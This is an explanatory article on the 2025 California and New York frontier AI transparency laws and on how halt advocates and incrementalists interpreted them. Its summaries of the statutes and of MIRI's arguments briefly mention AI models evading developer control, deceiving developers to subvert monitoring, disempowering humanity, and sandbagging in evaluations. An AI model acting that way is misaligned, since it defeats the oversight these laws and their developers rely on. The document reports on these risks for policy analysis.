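# How AI halt advocates and incrementalists interpreted the 2025 frontier AI transparency laws

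## What did the 2025 laws require, and who are the two camps?

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are the first US laws aimed at catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Companies that build the largest models must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, follow the practices they publish, and report serious incidents to the state.

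People who take the risk seriously disagree about what such laws are worth. Halt advocates want governments to stop the development of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose systems) or to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Incrementalists want governments to start with disclosure rules and add binding duties as evidence and state capacity grow. Much of the argument between them depends on what the two statutes contain, and secondary accounts, including some by large law firms, get parts of that wrong.

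### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 followed the failure of a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. According to a legislative analysis of the later bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down before they trained a model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable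 risk. The bill also provided for a state Board of Frontier Models, outside auditors, and fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He still agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

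Newsom then convened a working group of academics, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener reworked SB 53 along those lines. The Assembly committee called the result "a very light-touch approach". Late amendments lightened it further by removing a clause on independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) announced the signing exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

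### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies companies by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could pass the compute threshold and still be exempt from them.

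The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a precise meaning in the statute. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the harm has to be large: a single incident, to which a frontier model contributes materially, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
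- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Nor does a fall in share prices.

The central duty of a large developer is to publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute) describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it would judge a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the danger that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish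 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 sets no standard for what goes into the framework. Developers must explain, in the Assembly committee's words, "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company must then comply with its published framework and can be fined for a breach. The substantive limits in SB 53 are therefore the ones a company writes for itself, and it may change them if it does so publicly.

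Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card, the technical document that labs commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in July 2025 that the leading companies already published much of this material, though unevenly and under no obligation.

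A release-day report doesn't cover models still used only inside a company, and the Assembly committee thought the most serious risks might emerge well before release. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

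All frontier developers, large or not, must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Few kinds of incident are reportable. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of incidents, without names.

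SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Soon after the signing, a commenter on tlevin's (2025) explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, objected that this gave companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, since silence can never be false. In reply, tlevin said the required summaries prevent companies from staying silent altogether. That is true of official documents, but as the commenter pointed out, it doesn't cover interviews and blog posts, where companies still have an incentive to keep quiet.

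Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the final act does not. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also may not use contracts to stop them from making these reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

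Fines under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, which may be why other figures circulate. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this fine. The act also stops applying to the extent that Congress overrides state law on the subject.

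### The three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's law has existed in three forms, and a good many statements about it are true of only one of them.

The State Senate passed the bill, sponsored by Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, on 12 June 2025 (Gounardes, 2025). The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), went further than SB 53 by barring large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could have sought a court order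 or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Even this was not a licensing system, because the developer would have made the first judgement about its own model and the state would have had to go to court to contest it. The passed text also had no annual independent audit requirement and no section protecting whistleblowers, although two law-firm summaries differ. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both, and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit. Phillips-Robins and Singer recorded the absence of both when they compared the state bills in July 2025.

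The second stage was the signing in December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. The legislators won back some stricter terms, notably a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. They gave up the bar on risky releases and a coverage test based on spending on computing power, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue.

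However, this deal was a promise to amend. On 19 December, Hochul signed the June text, together with a memo recording the agreement, which DWT quotes. For some months, the statute therefore contained a ban on unreasonably risky AI releases, which its sponsors and the governor had already agreed to remove. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that the signed text would take effect on 19 March 2026, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's signature on the amendment to 27 March. Taken literally, these dates mean the ban was in effect for eight days.

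The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and put a close copy of SB 53 in its place.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | RAISE Act, March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | As SB 53 |
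| Scale of harm | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | As SB 53 |
| Bar on risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

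New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. In New York, the 72 hours begin as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The safety framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while SB 53 uses the verb "approaches". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, or may modestly signal that the state expects procedures to be actually in use.

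The larger difference is that the amendment created an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, with power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. In September 2026, Spangler reported the New York office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By November the office had opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

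### What neither law does

Neither law requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model, and neither limits a model's capabilities or computing power. The laws also don't require companies to build in a means of shutdown, which SB 1047 would have required. Gluck observes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test.

New York's registration rule bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The filing consists of names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the statute does not let the office turn a developer away because its model is dangerous. The civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. According to Spangler's report, Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", but the statute does not require them.

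In principle, then, a company could conclude that its new model poses a catastrophic risk, publish an honest summary of that conclusion, and release the model anyway. This would break neither law if the company's own safety framework allowed the release. Other laws, such as negligence law, might still apply.

### The two camps

Four organisations matter most on the halt side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wants an international agreement to halt development of more advanced AI. It also wants governments to build what it calls an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if they choose to. ControlAI, a campaign group that works largely by approaching legislators directly, wants a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement known for its street protests, wants a treaty to pause the training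 of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can build them safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The incrementalist side includes the groups that sponsored SB 53. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, campaigns for AI safety laws, and the Secure AI Project develops and promotes safety legislation. Economic Security California Action has a background in economic policy. Its statement on the signing, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), put wider access to computing power alongside safety, referring to the public computing cluster that SB 53 also provides for. The clearest case among developers is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supported SB 53 before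 it passed. It wants transparency rules for companies like itself and is also building the systems that halt advocates want stopped.

The labels are rough. They leave out people who wanted no state law at all, including trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53. They also group together people with very different ambitions. Wiener, Gounardes and Bores count as incrementalists, but each first proposed a bill that would have barred some releases, so their acceptance of a disclosure law is poor evidence that they thought disclosure was enough. The Future of Life Institute fits both labels. Many of its authors write as halt advocates, and it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but it also campaigns for ordinary bills that would regulate AI companies without stopping them.

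## What did each side expect beforehand, and what would have counted against it?

Whether the transparency laws gave anyone a reason to reconsider depends on what people had expected of them. The best evidence of those expectations is what people wrote before Newsom signed SB 53. The two camps agreed on more than their labels suggest, and people in both had reason to expect a weak law.

### MIRI's forecast of compromise

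MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024, after shifting its priorities from technical research to policy and public argument. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and restated that aim in April 2026. It believed that without such a shutdown, smarter-than-human systems with goals their developers did not intend would destroy humanity.

MIRI did not expect ordinary lawmaking to achieve this. Policymakers form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI feared that most legislation meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". A diluted bill becoming law fits that forecast well, so the passage of SB 53 alone could hardly count against it.

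A second claim in the strategy is easier to test. MIRI wrote that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they came to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. That would be wrong if a legislature imposed strong controls for some other reason, such as fear of cyberattacks, or if lawmakers accepted the extinction argument and still passed nothing strong. But MIRI could argue that a law with strong controls was not strong enough, because by its own account only a worldwide shutdown is enough.

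An early commenter on the strategy complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new about the period before the disaster, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. Another replied that an endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path to it, just as people can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. A third pointed out that climate forecasts for 2100 nearly always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. That seems right, and the remark about compromises is such an intermediate prediction. But it is vague, because MIRI gave no date and did not describe the weakest law it would accept as effective.

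### Why MIRI's researchers rejected Light-Touch

Barnett and Scher (2025) made the fuller argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published that May. They wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for the whole institute. They described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and graded each on four dangers: loss of control (AI systems disempower humanity), misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in of a bad order such as a permanent global dictatorship.

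| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies keep developing AI with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
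| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The grades are the authors' judgements, and they put no probabilities on them.

Barnett and Scher placed the world of 2025 roughly in the Light-Touch scenario, which they called "extremely unsafe". They argued that companies racing each other have little room for caution. The companies also won't be able to protect their model weights from foreign states before they build advanced systems, so rivals will steal the weights and the race will become international. Openly released capable models could help terrorists make biological weapons, which Barnett and Scher think are much easier to use than to defend against. They also doubted that the arrangement could last, because they found it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI affects national security.

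They then looked for ways in which Light-Touch might end well, and found three candidates:

- The US uses its lead in AI to force other countries into an agreement.
- Democratic countries build defensive technology good enough that nobody else's AI is a threat.
- The US and China watch each other's projects closely while both slowly develop more capable systems.

According to the paper, all three endings require alignment (giving AI systems the intended goals) to be fairly easy. If alignment is hard, even a well-defended or well-monitored country can build a system it cannot control.

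Disclosure law has very little bearing on this argument. Light-Touch, as Barnett and Scher define it, already allows some regulation, including security requirements and rules to reduce racing between companies. If SB 53 works, it improves the Light-Touch scenario but does not move the world out of it. Someone who accepts their reasoning could therefore welcome the law and still think the overall danger is about as great as before.

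In the paper, Barnett and Scher also asked which light-touch measures could better position the world to move to an off switch later, and gave transparency reporting requirements as an example, alongside export controls. This suggests that halt advocates did not necessarily oppose small steps. Barnett and Scher posed this as a research question and did not endorse any bill, but they left open a form of the stepping-stone claim, that a weak law makes a stronger one more likely.

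They also questioned whether a company would tell the government if it found evidence that its own system was dangerous. They asked how the government could prevent "sandbagging", where a company makes little effort to find a model's dangerous abilities or gives outside testers a weaker version.

An appendix lists the assumptions that would change the team's predictions and plans if they proved substantially wrong. They include that a long international halt is politically and technically feasible, that alignment is hard, that AI capable of catastrophe is years or decades away, not centuries, and that defensive technology will often lose to offensive technology. A state disclosure law tests none of these directly, though it comes closest to testing political feasibility. People on both sides might overlook that a complete failure of legislatures to act would have been bad news for MIRI's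 plan as well as for gradual regulation, since a halt requires governments to act on catastrophic risk far more drastically than SB 53 does.

### The Future of Life Institute and SB 1047

One halt organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had already campaigned for an ordinary bill, California's SB 1047, the year after it called for a pause. Its August 2024 newsletter, *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk*, covered SB 1047 warmly, listing prominent supporters and citing a poll in which 77% of Californians backed the bill's rules. The institute had also published a rebuttal of claims about the bill that it considered misleading or inaccurate. The same newsletter promoted an op-ed in which the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that humanity could not win an AI arms race.

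The institute could consistently want both a pause and a bill like SB 1047. But its support for a bill that would have barred some releases is poor evidence of what it expected from a law without such a bar. Support also isn't a forecast, because people support bills they think will probably fail or achieve little, as long as those bills are better than nothing.

The newsletter also quoted Anthropic's judgement that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". So in the summer of 2024, a leading halt organisation and the developer that best represents the incrementalists both leaned towards supporting the same binding bill.

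### The California working group's "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for Newsom's working group, took no position on any particular bill. It began from a dilemma described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to reduce the risk.

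The working group recommended rules that would produce evidence. Developers would publish their safety practices and test results, outside researchers would get legal protection to test models, employees could report dangers without retaliation, and companies would report harmful incidents. Governments would trust the developers' expertise but have independent people check their claims. Much was still undisclosed. An index had given major developers average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

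Much of the group's case rests on history. Researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first US regulation, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings, and had fought a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules also preempted (legally overrode) stronger state measures. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies should have to reveal early what they know, and that someone independent should verify it. A halt advocate could read the same facts more pessimistically, since the industry wanted the weak labelling rule and stronger protection took decades.

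The group also worried that time was short. By 1976, researchers were warning that computer systems were insecure. In 1988 a graduate student's worm compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day, and by then the network's basic design was hard to change. Seat belts took nearly a decade to go from Volvo's 1959 design to a US requirement for new cars, and the group wrote that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. It added that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, the consequences of inaction now are extremely serious.

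They called transparency "necessary but insufficient" and acknowledged the criticism that governments can engage in "transparency washing", collecting disclosures without changing anything. It would therefore count against their approach if nobody checks the disclosures or if nobody uses them. If SB 53 disappoints, though, they can fairly answer that the law requires no independent audits, so California has tried much more of the "trust" in "trust but verify" than the "verify".

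### Anthropic's case for disclosure first

In October 2024, a month after the SB 1047 veto, Anthropic, on the incrementalist side, published *The case for targeted regulation*. It urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, or by April 2026, because the chance to prevent risks in advance was "closing fast". Anthropic preferred a federal law but accepted state laws as a backstop.

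Besides publication, Anthropic at that stage wanted a way to verify what companies disclosed and rules that would push them to adopt effective safety frameworks. Regulators might, for example, specify the threats that every framework had to cover or the standard it had to meet. Anthropic's reason was that "Transparency alone does not guarantee robust policies", since a company could declare very weak ones.

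By the summer of 2025 the proposal was narrower. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published in July, called for the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test summaries, certify their own compliance, and face legal penalties for lying about it. It argued that agreed standards and reliable tests could take months or years to develop, and that rigid government standards would do harm because tests go out of date within months. It also argued that companies already disclosed a good deal voluntarily, but only a law could stop them from withdrawing those disclosures as their models grew more powerful. While standards and tests were being developed, disclosures could give policymakers "the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted".

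Since the 2024 version, self-certification had replaced outside verification, and the push for effective frameworks had been reduced to minimum standards that would develop as experts reached consensus. A halt advocate might see this as weakening that began before the legislature had even started. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it the right approach "at that time" in a June 2026 essay in which he asked for binding rules.

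The politics at the time also favoured a modest request. In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and Amodei attacked it in a New York Times op-ed. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI systems could change the world "fundamentally, within two years". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reproduced his warning that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, he asked the White House and Congress for a transparency standard instead.

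Judged by Anthropic's own forecasts, the weakest part of the disclosure-first case is its timing. In March 2025, Anthropic welcomed the California working group's draft and called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence. In the same statement, it said that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026. SB 53's duties began only in January 2026, and the first yearly summary of incidents was not due until January 2027. If powerful AI arrived by the end of 2026, lawmakers would have had less than a year to collect the evidence, understand it and pass a stronger law.

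Like MIRI, Anthropic left itself a way to explain an unfavorable outcome. The disclosures were supposed to show whether more regulation was warranted, so the absence of a stronger law doesn't by itself refute the argument. An incrementalist can reply that the evidence didn't justify one. Testing the argument properly requires looking at what companies disclosed and whether lawmakers used it.

### Three beliefs that people run together

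Optimism about regulation consists of at least three beliefs, though arguments about the transparency laws often treat it as a single attitude. SB 53 bears on these beliefs very differently.

The signing of SB 53 was good evidence that legislatures can act on catastrophic risk, which a person could reasonably have doubted after the SB 1047 veto. But neither camp's position depended on that doubt. MIRI expected legislation, though it thought the legislation would be poor, and the incrementalists were writing some.

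Hardly anyone quoted above believed that disclosure is enough. The working group denied it outright, and Anthropic denied it in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 proposal comes closest to that view, because it leaves open whether further rules are needed. Halt advocates are right that publishing a safety framework won't stop a dangerous model, but most incrementalists would agree with them.

The camps disagree mainly about whether stronger rules will come in time. That depends on how quickly laws grow stronger and how quickly AI becomes dangerous, and someone can be pessimistic about either. The camps also mean different things by "stronger rules". An incrementalist might be satisfied with compulsory testing and the power to block a dangerous release. Barnett and Scher want an international capacity to halt development, and they would regard a binding law in one state as far short of that. Both camps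 could therefore agree that a new law was binding and still disagree about whether it came close to what was needed.

### How much should the passage of a weak law change anyone's mind?

An update is a change in how likely someone thinks a claim is, based on new evidence. Its size depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The further the ratio is from 1, the more people should update.

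The following numbers are invented. The claim is that ordinary legislation will reach binding controls on frontier AI in time, and someone starts out thinking this 20% likely, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Then a weak law passes. This person had thought a weak law 80% likely if the claim is true, since gradual regulation has to start somewhere, and 60% likely if it is false, since legislatures also pass weak laws that lead nowhere. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio:

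1/4 × (0.8 / 0.6) = 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

Now suppose that a stronger law follows within a year. The person had given this a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false:

1/3 × (0.5 / 0.2) = 5/6, or a probability of about 45%.

The weak law raises the probability by five percentage points, and the stronger one raises it by about twenty more. If no stronger law passes within the year, the second ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 instead, and the probability falls from 25% to about 17%, slightly below the original 20%. On these numbers, the weak law's failure would have been more informative than its passage, because it would have cut the probability from 20% to about 11%.

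People who agree on the ratio but start from different probabilities will still disagree after the weak law passes. Someone who began at 5% moves to about 7%, and someone who began at 60% moves to about 67%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 55 to about 60 percentage points.

People may also disagree about the ratio. Someone who believes in crowding out, the claim that a weak law makes a stronger one less likely or later, might swap the first two numbers, using 0.6 if binding controls are coming in time and 0.8 if they are not. The same law then lowers the probability of timely controls from 20% to about 16%. This reasoning is legitimate as long as the person chose the numbers before the law passed, because numbers chosen afterwards can support any conclusion. Barnett and Scher graded risks only as low, mid or high, and Anthropic and the working group argued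 in words, so readers have to guess the ratios each side would have used.

New York's law is weaker evidence than California's because, once California had acted, a near copy in New York was fairly likely on either view. Multiplying by 0.8 / 0.6 again would largely count the same evidence twice.

Describing the event as "a weak law passed" leaves out the veto of SB 1047 and the loss of New York's bar on risky releases. With these included, the event closely fits MIRI's forecast of compromise. But incrementalists also had good reason to expect this result, because Newsom's own working group had favoured transparency and Anthropic had publicly asked for a disclosure law two months before SB 53. Passage alone therefore does little to show which camp was right.

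### Later events that would separate them

Some developments after passage would be much more probable on one view than on the other:

- A legislature adds a binding limit, such as compulsory outside testing or a bar on risky releases. This favours the incrementalists, and more strongly the sooner it happens. Anthropic's eighteen months give a rough date to check.
- Lawmakers rely on the disclosures when they write the stronger rule. This would support the disclosure-first argument in particular. A strong law passed in a panic after an accident would show that legislatures can act, but not that disclosure helped them do it.
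- Companies publish frameworks too vague to compare, or loosen them when a new model comes close to a limit. Either would count against the idea that disclosure produces useful evidence.
- Opponents of a stronger bill argue successfully that the existing laws already deal with the problem, or Congress replaces the state laws with something weaker. The first would be direct evidence of crowding out. The second would be more ambiguous, because Congress might have preempted the states anyway.
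- A government builds part of an off switch through ordinary legislation, without its lawmakers having accepted that AI could kill everyone. This would count against MIRI's claim that only such understanding produces strong enough laws. If lawmakers came to accept the danger and still passed only disclosure rules, that would count against the other half of the claim.
- A developer builds a model capable of causing a catastrophe before any binding rule takes effect. Stronger rules would then have come too late, however good the disclosures were.

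## How did halt advocates read the laws when they passed?

The Future of Life Institute publicly welcomed both transparency laws. It is the only one of the four halt organisations that left a clear record of its reaction at the time. It had campaigned for ordinary bills before, so its welcome is weak evidence of what the other three thought.

### The Future of Life Institute on SB 53

Michael Kleinman (2025), the institute's head of US policy, responded four days after Newsom signed SB 53. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, he called the signing "a landmark moment" because lawmakers had "finally begun establishing basic protections around advanced AI systems". He added that "more work remains", and the only further step he named was strong federal standards. He expected Republican and Democratic states to keep legislating until those exist.

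Kleinman argued from public opinion. He cited polling in which 82% of Republicans wanted limits on what AI may do and more than 70% of voters wanted the government to set safety standards. He also pointed to the Senate's 99-to-1 vote that summer against barring states from regulating AI. He did not mention superintelligence, extinction or a pause, and most incrementalists could have signed the statement as written.

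Kleinman wrote that the new protections in SB 53 were "the same safeguards" that exist for drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and sandwich shops. This comparison overstates what the law does. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new drug, while SB 53 lets a developer release any model that the developer's own safety framework allows. The comparison works better if Kleinman only meant that California had begun to move toward such safeguards.

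The institute's newsletter described the law more precisely. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an issue from around the end of October, said SB 53 introduced transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and a way to report critical incidents. Its editors hoped the rest of the country would follow California's example.

For a general audience, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly argued that AI companies should face the rules that other companies face. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, which announced advertisements about the 2026 elections, Anthony Aguirre asked for "common-sense safety standards" like those for every other powerful technology. That argument supports a disclosure law and a licensing system equally well, so it gives little idea of how much regulation the institute would have considered enough.

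### From a ban on risky releases to "a huge win"

In late summer 2025, the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature and still included a ban on releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The institute asked New Yorkers to message the governor. In *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies*, it likened the bill to SB 1047, called it a rare opportunity given federal inaction, and cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it. It also warned that the industry was probably spending millions of dollars to get it vetoed.

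The newsletter said the RAISE Act would prohibit the largest developers from releasing models that could kill or injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill's actual text was less strict, since it allowed a developer to release a model with some potential for such harm if the risk was reasonable. But it was fair to emphasize the ban, because it was the most important provision that the RAISE Act had and SB 53 lacked.

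In early December, a contributor to an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk also urged New Yorkers to phone Hochul and ask her to keep the provisions that went beyond SB 53. The writer considered the bill very basic regulation that should have passed years earlier, and conceded that SB 53 was better in places, such as counting 50 casualties as a catastrophe where the New York bill required 100. The writer still thought a call was worthwhile because it took only a few minutes. The appeal shows how someone could think a law modest and still work to protect it, but it did not depend on wanting a halt, so it is better evidence about safety-minded people in general than about halt advocates.

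On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the negotiations, reported that Hochul's rewrite removed the ban, the requirement for detailed safety standards, and the duty to report security incidents. Legislators won back incident reporting, but not the ban.

After Hochul signed, the institute's holiday newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), called the act's passage "a huge win" that made New York the second state to regulate the development of advanced AI. It listed the 72-hour reporting deadline, the duty to describe safety practices in detail, the penalties and the new oversight office. It did not mention the ban on risky releases, which the institute had made central to its appeal a few months before.

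The institute may have welcomed the weakened act because a veto or a retreat under federal pressure had seemed likely in early December. Route Fifty reported that Hochul at first treated her near copy of SB 53 as a final offer, that legislators could not accept it, and that the talks seemed to have reached a stalemate. The White House had also just issued an executive order directing federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws, which Kleinman attacked in the same newsletter as a gift to "Silicon Valley oligarchs".

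Campaigners also have ordinary reasons to call a result a win, such as thanking the legislators who fought for it and keeping supporters motivated. Gounardes, who had lost the strongest parts of his bill, called the law "an enormous win" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The institute's praise is therefore weak evidence of how much safer it thought the law made anyone. It had backed the bill with a release ban and then celebrated the act without one, and it would probably have celebrated almost any version that became law.

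### Can one organisation praise SB 53 and demand a prohibition?

On 22 October 2025, less than three weeks after Kleinman's statement, the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. By the end of the month the institute counted about 65,000 signatures. Some came from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a signature alone does not show that someone is a halt advocate.

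In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, compared the 2025 statement with two earlier letters. Its own 2023 letter was meant to establish a consensus that AI poses a risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute's letter of the same year asked for a specific policy on a clear schedule, a six-month pause. The 2025 statement also called for action and drew a broader coalition than either letter, but it gave no schedule or method.

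Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the statement did not say how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details. Alexander's defence is reasonable for a first statement, but it does not address what governments should do in the meantime.

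Halt advocates could consistently support SB 53 as a partial measure alongside the prohibition, because SB 53 regulates models that companies were already training and selling in 2025, while the prohibition concerns systems that nobody had built. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, the proposal is a much stricter version of what Kleinman had praised.

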